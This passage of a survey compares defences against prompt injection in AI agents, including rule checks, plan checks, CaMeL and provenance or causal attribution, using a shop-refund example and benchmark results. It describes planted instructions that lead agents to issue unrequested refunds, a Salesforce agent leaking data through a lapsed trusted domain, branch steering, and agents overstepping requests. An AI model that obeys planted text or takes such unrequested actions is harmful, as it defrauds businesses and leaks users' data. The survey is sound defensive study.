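Progent's rules are in JSON Schema, like the shop's refund schema, but Progent writes a new policy for each request, while the shop uses one schema for all tasks. For "Summarise the ticket for order 7316", neither Progent's policy nor Conseca's should permit a refund, so both systems should block the injected one. They can do this because a model has interpreted what the worker asked for. Writing the policy therefore requires a judgement about the user's intent, even though enforcing it doesn't involve checking the agent's reasons. "Sort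 out order 7316" is as ambiguous to the policy writer as it is to the agent, and Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that a vague request produces a broad policy.

### Labels from a model, verdicts from rules

Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, divide the work differently. Their rules stay the same for every task, and a model describes each proposed call by choosing from fixed labels. The first rule that matches the labels decides. If the model chose sensibly, the three lamp refunds would look like this:

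| Question for the model | "Please refund order 7316" | "Summarise the ticket" | "Sort out order 7316" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the user want an action? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the goal clear? | Clear | Clear | Ambiguous |
| How risky is it? | High | High | High |
| Does the tool serve the goal? | Directly | No | Directly |
| Do the arguments fit the request? | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Verdict of the rules** | Allow | Deny | Deny and ask the user |

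This is the only system in this section that could catch the misread goal, because it has a rule for risky calls that follow ambiguous requests. But the rule depends on the model's labels. If the model marked a $64.50 refund as low-risk, the rules would allow the refund in the third history.

Ma and colleagues ran MetaPermit on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a set of more open-ended tasks. With the open model Qwen3-235B, attacks succeeded 26.49% of the time without a defence and never with MetaPermit. But MetaPermit also reduced task completion across all the attacked runs from 62% to 50%. Almost all of the loss came from AgentDyn, where completion dropped from 45% to 9% on the shopping tasks and from 69% to 19% on the GitHub tasks. Those tasks often require the agent to follow helpful instructions from third parties, which are hard to distinguish from injections when a check relies only on the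 user's request.

MetaPermit is also less consistent than a fixed rule such as an ordinary spending limit, which always gives the same verdict on the same call. Ma and colleagues submitted 50 calls 20 times each, using another open model, MiniMax-M2.7. The model produced the same full set of labels in all 20 runs for only 6% of the calls. Many differences in the labels didn't affect the verdict, which was the same in all 20 runs for 42% of the calls, compared with 32% when the model gave the verdict directly.

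In a further test, the team gave the labelling model 95 malicious calls along with text that revealed the rules and told it which labels to choose. The text changed the risk label to a permissive value in 16.8% of cases, but the rules still blocked all 95 calls because the model kept marking the arguments as not fitting the request. Ma and colleagues caution that this is an experimental result and that the rules can't verify whether a label is correct.

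### Permitted calls that add up to harm

A rule that checks each call separately can miss harm caused by two calls together. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from an old one, and then to publish the project on GitHub. The file contains a private API key, a password that programs use, so publishing the project leaks the key. The team at Brown University saw this happen with Claude 4.5 Haiku, with no attacker involved.

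Adam and colleagues argue that a fixed policy for all tasks could prevent this only with a blanket restriction, such as cutting off network access, which users would soon disable. A rule about sequences of actions can be more selective. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a system that can block network communication after the agent has read sensitive data, even if it permits each action on its own. Such a system could stop the leak, though, only if it classified the configuration file as sensitive.

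Conseca checks each action separately. Tsai and Bagdasarian name this as a weakness, because each email can be harmless even when together they flood an inbox. They later worked with Tiffany and Zhang on Sapien, whose policies specify permitted sequences of actions. For the refund to "the person who sent me money last week", the agent must first list the transactions. It may then send money only to a sender in that list, and only in an amount that appears there.

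The team assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent completely and checked whether the policy allowed *any* series of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. This is a fairer test of a policy than counting successful attacks, since an attack can also fail because the model ignores it.

| Share of attacks that the policy rules out | List of permitted tools | Sapien |
|---|---|---|
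| AgentDojo, short tasks | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, long tasks | 32.4% | 64.6% |

The ranges cover four models, and the figures for long tasks come from Gemini 3.8 Flash. On AgentDojo, even a plain list of allowed tools does well, because most of the attacks need a tool that the user's task doesn't. The attacks the team wrote for the long tasks instead misuse tools the task requires, such as by changing a rejected job candidate's feedback to "strong hire". Sapien still allowed about a third of those. The strong AgentDojo results for Progent and MetaPermit may therefore overstate how well they would do against an attacker who stays within the task's permissions. Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't stop such attacks, for example when someone tricks a shopping agent into preferring one legitimate product over another.

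### Rules loosen in use

Permissions can become too broad without anyone changing the policy. In 2025 the security company Noma planted instructions in a web form that Salesforce's agent later read, and got the agent to send customer data to an outside server. O'Reilly reports that the server's domain was on Salesforce's list of trusted addresses, but the domain's registration had lapsed and the researchers had bought it for about five dollars.

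A restriction can also be lost between two systems. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The policy records this limit correctly, but the mail service receives a credential that permits sending mail in general. The service's own check then works as designed when it accepts a message to Bob.

Users also loosen rules deliberately, to avoid interruptions. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask permission before running a shell command, but users can write "allow-rules" that let matching commands run without a prompt. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users in June 2026 had written at least one by hand. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters, such as one that permits every command starting with `python`. An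 interpreter runs whatever code it receives, so in practice such a rule allows almost anything. Permission prompts were bypassed from the start in 25% of interactive sessions.

Anthropic doesn't say whether the 5% and the 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that allowed almost anything. If they are shares of only those who had written a rule, about 24% of active users had such a permissive rule. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing prompts with its own monitor model, so it had a reason to stress how badly hand-written rules work.

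Developers also set these rules for themselves and can change them whenever a permission prompt annoys them. A support worker usually can't raise the shop's refund limit, so a policy may be more reliable when someone else controls it. But a refund limit is easy to state because a refund has an amount, while a shell command has no comparable value to cap. A developer who wants the agent to run its own Python code has few ways to permit useful programs without also permitting harmful ones.

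## Second view: compare each call with a plan made in advance

Fixed rules limit which refunds the agent may make, whatever the worker asked for, while a *plan check* depends on the request. Before the agent opens any ticket or email, a model lists the steps the request calls for. Software then compares each of the agent's calls with that list.

A plan made in advance helps because a planted instruction can only influence decisions that a model makes after reading it. If the model has already chosen its steps, an email it reads later can't add another, however cleverly the email is worded. The plan check also doesn't have to recognise the instruction, as a detector does. Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that a detector which recognises 99% of planted instructions fails as security, because attackers will look for the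 other 1%.

Conseca and Progent also start from the user's request, but they write permissions, such as "may issue refunds". A plan lists the calls themselves.

### PlanGuard

Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, describe a plan check that leaves the agent itself unchanged.

1. A language model called the isolated planner receives the user's instruction *I* and the tool definitions *T*, and nothing that the agent reads later. It produces a reference set of actions, each consisting of a tool and its argument values: S<sub>ref</sub> = P(I, T).
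2. The agent works as usual. PlanGuard intercepts each call before it runs.
3. Ordinary code compares the call with the reference set. An identical call runs. If the tool isn't in the set, the code blocks the call. If the tool is there but the values differ, the call goes to a second check.
4. In the second check, a language model decides whether the difference is harmless, as when the planner wrote "last_week" and the agent "lastweek". It receives the instruction, the reference set, the call and the agent's own reasoning (a disputed choice, since planted text may have shaped that reasoning).

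When the worker types "Summarise the ticket for order 7316", the planner should list only opening the ticket. The injected $64.50 refund uses a tool that isn't in the set, so the code blocks it without calling a model.

The kettle refund is harder to plan in advance. The worker asked for a refund on order A-10482, so the refund tool is in the set, but the planner can't list the amount because nobody has looked up the price yet.

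| Call | Difference from the plan | What the second check should do |
|---|---|---|
| $40 on A-10482 | Amount not in the plan | Pass it |
| $125 on A-10482 | Amount not in the plan | Block it, but it has no price to compare |
| $480 on A-20977 | Different order | Block it |
| $15 on A-10311 | Different order | Block it |

A fixed rule that looks up the kettle's price handles the $125 refund better than a plan check does. But no rule in the earlier table stopped the $15 shipping refund. A plan check has a good chance of stopping it, because the worker never mentioned that order.

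Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which an attacker plants text to cause direct harm or steal data. They used DeepSeek-V3.2 for both the agent and the checks, and told the agent to obey any command it found in a tool's output, so that the model's own resistance to such commands wouldn't hide PlanGuard's effect.

| | No defence | Exact comparison only | Full PlanGuard |
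|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, direct harm | 56.90% | 0% | 0% |
| Successful attacks, data stealing | 88.67% | 0% | 0% |
| False-block rate, direct harm | – | 27.00% | 0.97% |
| False-block rate, data stealing | – | 38.01% | 3.28% |

Overall, the attack success rate fell from 72.8% to zero, with a false-block rate of 1.49%. The exact comparison was enough to stop every attack, and the second check made the system usable.

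These tasks are very easy to plan because each takes a single step, with about two tools to choose from. The benchmark has 17 tools for the users' tasks and 62 for the attacks, so comparing tool names probably stopped most attacks, and the second check probably added little security. An attack that needs the *same* tool as the user's task, like the $480 refund, would test the second check properly.

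PlanGuard needs up to two extra model calls, one for the planner and one for the second check. Gong and Deng give no figures for the added time or money, though they suggest that smaller models could do both jobs.

They also find a use for the schema check. An attacker might try to get a call past the second check by hiding a persuasive message in the call's arguments. A field that the schema restricts to a date or currency has no room for such a message, but the body of an email does.

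### CaMeL

PlanGuard lets the agent choose its calls and then inspects them. In CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, the plan is a program that makes the calls, so the agent doesn't choose them.

CaMeL builds on a two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes the program in a restricted form of Python. The quarantined model reads emails and other untrusted text but can't call tools. Whatever it extracts goes into the program's variables, and the privileged model never receives their contents.

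Suppose the worker types "Refund whatever the customer says arrived broken in order A-10482." The program might look like this:

```python
order = look_up_order("A-10482")
email = open_email(order.customer)
item = ask_quarantined_model("Which item arrived broken?", email)
issue_refund(order_id="A-10482", amount=order.price_of(item), reason="damaged")
```

The program contains one refund, with its order number already set, so a request in the email for $480 on another order has no effect. Researchers call this property *control-flow integrity*, which means that only trusted information determines which calls the program can make and in what order.

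But the email still determines `item`, so a dishonest customer could claim the toaster. CaMeL deals with this by labelling every value with where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their labels, so here both `item` and the amount carry the label of the customer's email. The shop could write a policy that lets a refund run if its amount depends only on the worker's words and the order database, and otherwise requires the worker's approval.

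*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable number of tasks. DeepMind's researchers did not consider the problem solved. As Willison notes, they warned that someone has to write and maintain the policies, and that people who get too many approval requests start approving everything.

Later work has supported the security result but raised doubts about how much CaMeL reduces task completion. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents, each running CaMeL without any data policies. The attack success rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5% with GPT-4.1 and from 24.6% to 0.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. With GPT-5.5, no attack succeeded even without CaMeL, though the paper cautions that stronger attacks might. On a second benchmark, which covers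 industrial maintenance work, CaMeL reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

The few attacks that succeeded all worked the same way. One agent read a planted instruction and copied it into its request to a second agent, which treated the request as coming from its user and planned accordingly. Each agent kept to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents pass instructions and data in separate fields, after which no attack succeeded.

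Another advantage of a program is that other software can analyse it before it runs. *CaMeLoT* (2026) translates a CaMeL plan into a form suitable for a model checker, a tool that tests every possible path through a system. The plan runs only if all the required properties hold. The shop could require, for instance, that no path reaches a refund without first confirming the return. *CaMeLoT* treats any value of uncertain origin as untrusted, so it may reject a harmless plan. It can test whether a plan follows the shop's rules, but not whether the worker wanted that plan.

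### Choosing between planned branches

Plans often need alternatives. A worker might type "If the lamp arrived broken, refund it; otherwise send the tracking number." The customer's message then determines which branch runs, so a customer who lies about the damage gets a refund without planting any instruction. Security researchers call this *branch steering*.

A plan that covers more situations needs more branches, which gives an attacker more chances to steer the agent. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The system's plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo, and it kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

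*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) introduces 101 tasks to measure the problem. On the tasks that ordinary agents could also attempt, attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an agent with no plan and 89.5% against one with a fixed plan. COBRA, the defence the paper proposes, sets limits for each branch in advance, such as which sites it may contact and which values it may send. It stopped every attack and kept 97% of the plan-based agent's performance on harmless tasks. The same team designed the test and the defence, so other attacks may succeed against COBRA.

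COBRA sets limits by attaching argument policies to parts of a plan. In the lamp case, these policies could restrict the refund to order 7316 and the price paid. They wouldn't show whether the lamp was broken, but a human worker reading the same message wouldn't know either.

### "Do what the email asks"

Some requests leave the decision itself to the material. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, sort requests by how much they leave open:

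- The user gives the action and all its values, such as a new postal address.
- The user gives the action but leaves values open, as in "Pay the bill in bill-december-2023.txt".
- The user leaves the action open, as in a request to do everything on a to-do list.

PlanGuard has trouble when a request leaves out values that the tool call needs. Gong and Deng acknowledge that for "Pay the bill in the email", the planner can confirm that the user wants to pay something but not how much or to whom.

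A fixed list can't work for an open action, even in principle. *ARGUS* (2026) writes the correct next action as a<sub>t</sub> = π(q, C<sub>t</sub>), where *q* is the request and *C<sub>t</sub>* is everything the agent has read so far. A plan made at the start depends only on *q*. Suppose the request is "do what the email asks." If one email calls for a refund and another for a new lamp, the correct action differs, but the planner has the same input both times. Adding branches to the plan helps only if the planner can foresee what an email might ask for.

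AgentDojo hardly tests this. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, count only 6 of its 97 tasks that need replanning along the way, so a system could fail all six and lose about six percentage points. They built AgentDyn's 60 tasks so that all of them need it. These are the shares that three commercial models completed with no attack present:

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
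|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 53.3% | 51.7% | 60.0% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 36.7% | 33.3% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 25.0% | 13.3% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |

DRIFT makes a plan at the start but lets a model approve departures from it. Agents in the test were told never to ask the user for confirmation, which ruled out one way of recovering when a plan runs out. Still, when Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ActGuard*, ran the same tasks under attack with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, CaMeL again completed none. It took 212 seconds per task, compared with 54 for an undefended agent, and used about twice as many tokens. Wang and colleagues attribute this to repeated attempts to repair blocked programs.

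They also measured how often a plan made at the start matched what the task turned out to need. With no attack present, the plan matched in 10% to 16% of cases, depending on the model, while predictions of just the next tool were right 59% to 72% of the time. Most of this gap could come from the scoring, because a plan matches only if every step does. AgentDyn tasks take about seven steps, and if each step were predictable 66% of the time, independently of the others, all seven would match in only 0.66<sup>7</sup>, or about 5%, of cases. The figures do show that small uncertainties add up quickly over a long task.

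Plan-based systems stay secure on open requests. In tests by Ma, Li and colleagues, a standard attack on an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user had left the action open, and in under 65% of other cases. DRIFT and Progent held the attack success rate to 11% or less in every category. Unfortunately, this was because the plan or policy for many open requests allowed only reading. The agent could open the to-do list but couldn't act on any item, whether the user or an attacker had written it.

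*APEX* (2026) points out that when a task legitimately departs from its plan, the system must either refuse and fail the task, or judge the departure using material that an attacker may have shaped.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents FIDES, which lets the planner choose one action at a time but hides untrusted content from it. This is more flexible than a complete program written in advance, but Foerster and colleagues consider both designs fundamentally limited when untrusted data specify the sequence of actions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a successor to FIDES, PRUDENTIA, which needs fewer human approvals on tasks that depend on data.

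*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) lets a plan change after a step fails, but limits the information about the failure that reaches the planner. The failing agent can send only a reason chosen from a fixed list. With a list of eight reasons, a hostile agent could convey at most log<sub>2</sub> 8 = 3 bits per failure, far too little to spell out an instruction. In tests with two versions of GPT-5.6, Kaer blocked 92.3% and 88.0% of attacks and completed about 65% of ordinary tasks. This works for a refund that fails because the order number is wrong. It doesn't help with "do what the email asks", because Kaer withholds the email's request from the planner.

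ActGuard predicts the next few tools an agent is likely to call. If the agent calls a different one, a model reads the suspicious passages and removes those it considers malicious. On the AgentDyn tasks under attack, ActGuard completed 47.5% of tasks and let 2.1% of attacks through, while DRIFT completed 19.1% and let 3.6% through. However, ActGuard's security depends on a model's judgement of text that an attacker may have written.

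### When the planner misreads the request too

Gong and Deng call the user's instruction "the absolute root of trust" and assume that it reflects what the user really wants. Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that CaMeL relies on a similar assumption.

In the lamp's third history, the worker typed "Sort out order 7316" and wanted a new lamp sent. The isolated planner gets the same four words as the agent and may well interpret them as a request for a refund. The agent's refund call then matches the plan, and PlanGuard approves it. If the planner chose a replacement instead, the code would block the refund, but only by luck. Using the same model for both roles, as Gong and Deng did in their experiment, probably makes a shared mistake more likely.

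Isolating the planner can even make the mistake harder to avoid. If the customer's message asks for a new lamp, the agent can use that request but the planner never sees it, because the isolation that blocks planted instructions also blocks helpful text.

A planner could ask the worker before settling on a plan. COBRA does this when a security-critical value is missing and no approved source can supply it. Here no value is missing, because the worker gave the order number and the database has the price. Asking here would require the planner to detect that the *action* is ambiguous. A worker who read the finished plan carefully could object to the refund before it went out.

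Comparing calls with a plan works better for overeager actions, at least when something the agent reads prompts them. The planner doesn't know that the earlier order came late, so it can't include the $15 shipping refund. But it could itself make the mistake behind the "clean up old branches" incident, because the user's request could be read broadly. A plan to delete branches on the shared server would then authorise the command.

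A fixed program can also carry on after something has gone wrong. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw agents ask for data on one machine or period and receive data for a similar one, because the right data weren't available. The program had no step to check for this, so it used the substitute. In the shop, if a lookup returned the customer's other order, the program could refund the wrong price even though every call matched the plan.

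## Third view: demand reasons that can be traced or tested

A plan check settles the agent's steps before the agent has read anything, so it fails on requests like "do what the email asks". People who hold the third view let the agent read first and choose its own steps, but before a call with real consequences runs, they want reasons for it that someone other than the agent can check. One way to check is to trace the parts of the call back to what the user wrote and what the tools returned. Another is to change what the agent has read and see whether it still makes the call.

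He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *AttriGuard* that a hijacked model can make up a respectable reason for a malicious action. Asking the agent why it made the call is therefore simpler, but may not reveal the real reason.

*From Evidence to Action* (2026) gives an example of missing support. To refund a charge, C2, as a duplicate, an agent needs evidence that C2 is a duplicate, that it is still eligible for a refund, and that the amount is right. Looking up another charge, C1, provides none of this, even if the amounts match. In the shop, if two customers had bought the same $64.50 lamp and the agent had looked up only the other customer's order, its refund on order 7316 would be correct by luck and would still pass every rule in the shop's argument policy.

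### ProvenanceGuard's three levels

She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, built a system for catching agents that misunderstand a request or make unjustified assumptions about it. The system, ProvenanceGuard, looks for three kinds of error:

1. *Wrong tool.* The user asks the agent to "request $30" from Daniel, and the agent calls the tool that sends money.
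2. *Wrong values.* The agent picks the right tool but enters $300 where the user said $30.
3. *Unjustified interpretation.* The user tells the agent to "handle" a payment request, and the agent pays it. It could also have declined the request or asked what to do.

The paper defines a condition for each level. For the choice of tool, the condition is

ToolProven(t, q, D) = ∃ d ∈ D, s ∈ S : SpecifiedBy(t, d) ∧ ContributeTo(s, q) ∧ RelevantTo(d, s).

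Here *t* is the tool, *q* is the user's request, *D* is the documentation for all the tools, and *S* is the set of possible subtasks, each small enough for a single call. In words, the tool must have a documentation entry *d*, and the tool as described there must be suited to some subtask *s* that would advance the user's request.

In the $30 example, the money-sending tool has a documentation entry and is well suited to the subtask "send money to Daniel", but that subtask doesn't advance the request to get money from Daniel. The subtask "request money from Daniel" does advance it, but the tool can't do that. No subtask meets both requirements, so the call fails the test.

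ProvenanceGuard requires that each value can be derived from evidence in the user's request or in earlier tool results. The value doesn't have to match the evidence exactly. For example, an amount of $1,700 has enough support if the user owes two months' rent at $850 a month. Tracing alone isn't enough, so the values together must also suit the subtask. In the kettle example, the $125 refund can be traced to the order lookup, but it is unsound because $125 is the price of the whole order, not of the kettle.

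Some values, such as the body of an email, have no source to trace because the agent is supposed to compose them. ProvenanceGuard exempts these values, so it can't verify that an email's text is what the user wanted.

The condition for interpretation is that no other call would be equally well supported:

InterpProven(t, a, …) = ¬∃ (t′, a′) : (t′, a′) ≢ (t, a) ∧ Admissible(t′, a′, …),

where *a* stands for the call's values and a call is "admissible" if it passes the tool and value conditions for the same subtask. This test is aimed at the lamp's third history, in which the worker typed "Sort out order 7316" and wanted a new lamp sent. A refund and a replacement both fit those words, so ProvenanceGuard should block the refund and have the agent ask. It doesn't have to work out which one the worker meant. MetaPermit's model only labels a request as clear or ambiguous, while ProvenanceGuard's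 has to look for an actual alternative.

Taken literally, the condition would block almost everything. Even "Please refund order 7316" leaves open whether the money goes back to the customer's card or becomes store credit. A model has to decide which differences matter, and the formula includes no rule for doing so.

### From the conditions to a working check

ProvenanceGuard ignores tools that only read information. For the others, it runs the three checks in order and stops at the first failure, using a language model for the judgements. The prompt for the interpretation check leaves out the agent's proposed call, so that the model does not try to justify the call or look for an alternative.

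The working system is weaker than the formal definition in one respect. To save time and avoid conflicting plans, it takes the subtask from the agent's own plan, so the tool check tests only whether the tool suits that subtask. If the agent's plan is "send $30 to Daniel", the money-sending tool passes this check. She and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong plan can justify a call.

This matters for the lamp's second history, in which the worker asked for a summary and the ticket contained a planted instruction. The hijacked agent's plan would probably be "refund order 7316", and the refund tool fits that plan. The later checks might still stop the call, but the study covered only honest mistakes, not planted instructions.

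The team tested ProvenanceGuard with 11 models on records of agents' runs, known as traces. For comparison, the same models acted as ordinary judges. Each one received the context, the proposed action and definitions of the three kinds of error, and decided in one step whether the action was misaligned. The team also tried putting all the provenance questions into a single prompt. These are the averages over the 11 models:

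| | One-step judge | Provenance questions in one prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned traces missed, Agent-SafetyBench | 44.3% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
| Misaligned traces missed, WorkBench | 32.4% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| Aligned traces stopped, Agent-SafetyBench | 10.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Successful traces stopped, WorkBench | 31.2% | 36.8% | 13.0% |

The gains were smaller on WorkBench, a set of office tasks, probably because its errors are more varied. The team chose Agent-SafetyBench cases in which the agent acted without necessary information, which is the error the interpretation check is designed to catch. In WorkBench, the errors include wrong tools and wrong values, and spotting those still depends heavily on how good the judging model is.

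Strong models also had less room to improve on WorkBench. GPT-5 missed only 2.3% of misaligned traces as a one-step judge and 7.4% with ProvenanceGuard, though the difference was not statistically significant. The main benefit of ProvenanceGuard for a model like that is fewer interruptions, since GPT-5 stopped 45.2% of successful traces as a one-step judge and 13.2% with ProvenanceGuard.

WorkBench counts a run as successful if the agent produced the expected result, even if the request was vague and the agent guessed right. Stopping the agent to ask about a vague request might have been reasonable, so the 13.0% is not strictly a false-block rate.

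The 14.5% false-block rate on Agent-SafetyBench comes from only 34 aligned traces. The increase over the one-step judge was not statistically significant, and She and colleagues warn against reading much into that result with so few cases. If the Agent-SafetyBench rates held for the shop's refunds and 1 in 1,000 refunds were unsound, about 1 in 41,000 of those that passed ProvenanceGuard would be unsound, compared with 1 in 2,000 for the one-step judge. ProvenanceGuard would also needlessly interrupt about 145 of every 1,000 acceptable refunds.

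The results may also overstate how well ProvenanceGuard works. The traces contained no plans, so GPT-5 reconstructed them afterwards with access to the agent's actual call. A real agent's plan could be vaguer or less accurate.

ProvenanceGuard made an average of 3.6 model calls per case. On four commercial models, it cost an average of $0.011 per case, compared with $0.003 for the one-step judge. It took 2.9 seconds with a fast Google model and 7.5 seconds with a small model on the team's own hardware. Using a cheaper model can offset the extra cost. GPT-5 mini with ProvenanceGuard cost less than GPT-5 as a one-step judge and missed 1.2% of the misaligned Agent-SafetyBench traces, compared with 27.3% for GPT-5.

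### Tracing values by rule

Software can do some of the tracing without a model's judgement. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends linking sources, arguments, outputs and whatever later uses those outputs into a single chain. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) presents a system called PACT that attaches a tag to every value:

π(v) = ⟨O(v), τ(v), B(v)⟩.

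*O(v)* is the set of sources that contributed to the value, *τ(v)* is how far the system trusts it, and *B(v)* lists any requirements it hasn't yet met. Each tool argument has a contract that specifies which tags are acceptable, and ordinary code checks the value's tags against that contract before the call runs. CaMeL's labels work in a similar way, but PACT sets separate requirements for each argument's role. The shop could require that the order number come from a worker and the amount from the order database.

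That contract would stop the $480 refund in the kettle example, because the order number came from the customer's email. It wouldn't stop the injected lamp refund, even though nobody asked for a refund, because both values have good sources. The worker typed the number 7316 when asking for a summary, and the agent can look up the $64.50 in the database.

Rules of this kind also need accurate records. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a system in which the agent states where each value came from and whether it copied, derived or generated it. The system does not fully rely on these statements, because they come from the agent under suspicion.

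### AttriGuard: weaken the text and try again

In the second history of the lamp example, the agent issues a refund because the ticket contains an instruction to do so. Tracing can miss this, but an experiment could reveal it. Suppose the agent could still use the ticket as information but could not follow instructions in it. An agent asked for a summary should then have no reason to refund anything.

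AttriGuard runs this experiment on each tool call before allowing it.

1. The agent proposes a call after reading everything as usual.
2. A language model rewrites the material that the agent's tools returned. It turns structured data into prose, so that `{"amount": 100, "to": "X"}` becomes "The amount is 100 and the recipient is X." It also turns instructions into reports, so that an order to send a document becomes a remark that, according to the text, someone ought to send it.
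3. AttriGuard gives the agent's model the user's request, the agent's actual past actions and the rewritten material, and asks it for the next call. Keeping the past actions fixed prevents the rerun from drifting off on a different but harmless path.
4. If the rerun doesn't use the same tool, AttriGuard blocks the original call. If it produces an identical call, the original runs. If only the values differ, another model judges whether the original call is consistent with the user's task.

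A stricter setting also weakens the reasons given in the text. If the text states that the agent can't finish its task without paying someone, the rewritten version mentions only a claimed link between the payment and the task.

AttriGuard is an approximation of a quantity that the paper calls the control effect:

CE(c) = log p(c) − log p⁰(c),

where *p(c)* is the probability that the agent makes call *c* after reading the original material, and *p⁰(c)* is the probability if that material could inform the agent but not steer it. Suppose the injected refund has a probability of 0.9 with the original ticket and 0.01 with the steering removed. Its control effect is log 90, or about 4.5. A refund that the worker asked for might go from 0.95 to 0.90, an effect of only 0.05. Commercial models usually don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard checks whether the call reappears in the rerun.

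He et al. tested AttriGuard on AgentDojo with four kinds of prewritten attack. The table gives results for two of the four models, and the times come from runs under one of the attacks.

| | No defence | AttriGuard | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | | | |
| Successful attacks | 16.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Tasks completed with no attack | 57.6% | 67.4% | 38.0% |
| Seconds per task | 11.5 | 32.4 | 165.5 |
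| **Llama 3.3 70B** | | | |
| Successful attacks | 15.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Tasks completed with no attack | 59.8% | 54.4% | 37.0% |
| Seconds per task | 14.2 | 41.2 | 105.4 |

AttriGuard roughly tripled the time per task and doubled the number of tokens with Llama. Gemini's higher completion rate could be due to chance or to an instruction AttriGuard adds, which tells the agent to make independent calls together. Long tasks are harder for AttriGuard because every legitimate call has to pass its own rerun. On travel bookings, which can take up to 18 calls, Llama's completion rate fell by about 20 percentage points.

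Letting the agent work from the rewritten material and skipping the comparison would take less computation. With GPT-4.1 mini, this also stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 61.8% of tasks instead of 70.6%, because rewriting can lose details that the agent needs. When the team rewrote less, only turning structured data into prose, 12.2% of attacks succeeded.

The team then tested the stricter setting against an automated attacker that could revise its planted text up to 200 times per case. The attacker had full knowledge of the defence and knew which calls it had blocked. Over 61 cases, the attacker succeeded in 6.6% with Gemini and 9.8% with Llama. On Gemini, the best of three other defences let through 29.5% of attacks and the worst let through 82.0%. Raising the limit to 500 attempts gave the attacker no further successes against AttriGuard.

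The successful attacks all aimed to get the agent to visit a particular website. The attacker could do this without giving an order, just by mentioning that more information was available there, because looking up more information can seem like part of the user's task. The $15 shipping refund could get through the same way. The customer's email only mentioned that an earlier order had come late, and that remark would remain after the rewriting.

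AttriGuard isn't meant to handle requests that leave the whole decision to untrusted text, such as "Complete the to-do list in this file". The team removed 62 of the benchmark's 944 cases because they were of this kind or were attacks that need no tool call.

### CausalArmor: remove one piece at a time

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, measure influence more directly. When the agent proposes a call that could do harm, CausalArmor removes the user's request from the conversation and calculates how much less likely the call becomes. It then restores the request and does the same for each tool result in turn. The influence of a piece of text *X* on a call *Y* in context *C* is

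Δ<sub>X</sub>(Y) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X),

which CausalArmor divides by the number of tokens in *Y* so that long and short calls are comparable. It flags a tool result *S* if

Δ<sub>S</sub> > Δ<sub>U</sub> − τ,

where *U* is the user's request and *τ* is a margin. At the default margin of zero, CausalArmor flags any tool result with more influence than the request. A larger margin flags more.

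Here is how this could work for the lamp, with invented numbers and a call 20 tokens long:

| | "Please refund order 7316" | "Summarise the ticket", with planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability with everything present | −4 | −4 |
| Without the worker's request | −40 | −5 |
| Without the ticket | −8 | −44 |
| Influence of the request, per token | 1.8 | 0.05 |
| Influence of the ticket, per token | 0.2 | 2.0 |
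| Result | Call runs | Ticket flagged |

A small open model, Gemma 3 12B, calculates the probabilities in place of the agent's own model and can process all versions of the conversation in one batch. If nothing is flagged, the call runs. Otherwise, another model removes instructions from the flagged text, CausalArmor blanks out the reasoning the agent wrote after reading that text, and the agent chooses again.

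Blanking out the agent's reasoning prevents it from following an instruction that is no longer in the text. In one test, a landlord's notice contained a planted claim that the file was in "preview mode" and that the agent had to send money to unlock it. The agent had already accepted this claim in its notes, so it sent the money even after the notice had been cleaned. On average, 1.75% of attacks succeeded without blanking and 0.29% with it.

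The team tested CausalArmor on AgentDojo and on DoomArena, a simulated shop. In DoomArena, an attacker model reads the agent's conversations and uses them to rewrite the product catalogue. Each pair of figures below gives the result without a defence, then with CausalArmor. The AgentDojo attack rates are for its standard attack.

| Benchmark and agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed with no attack | Time with no attack |
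|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.5% → 0.6% | 53.6% → 56.3% | 1.30 times as long |
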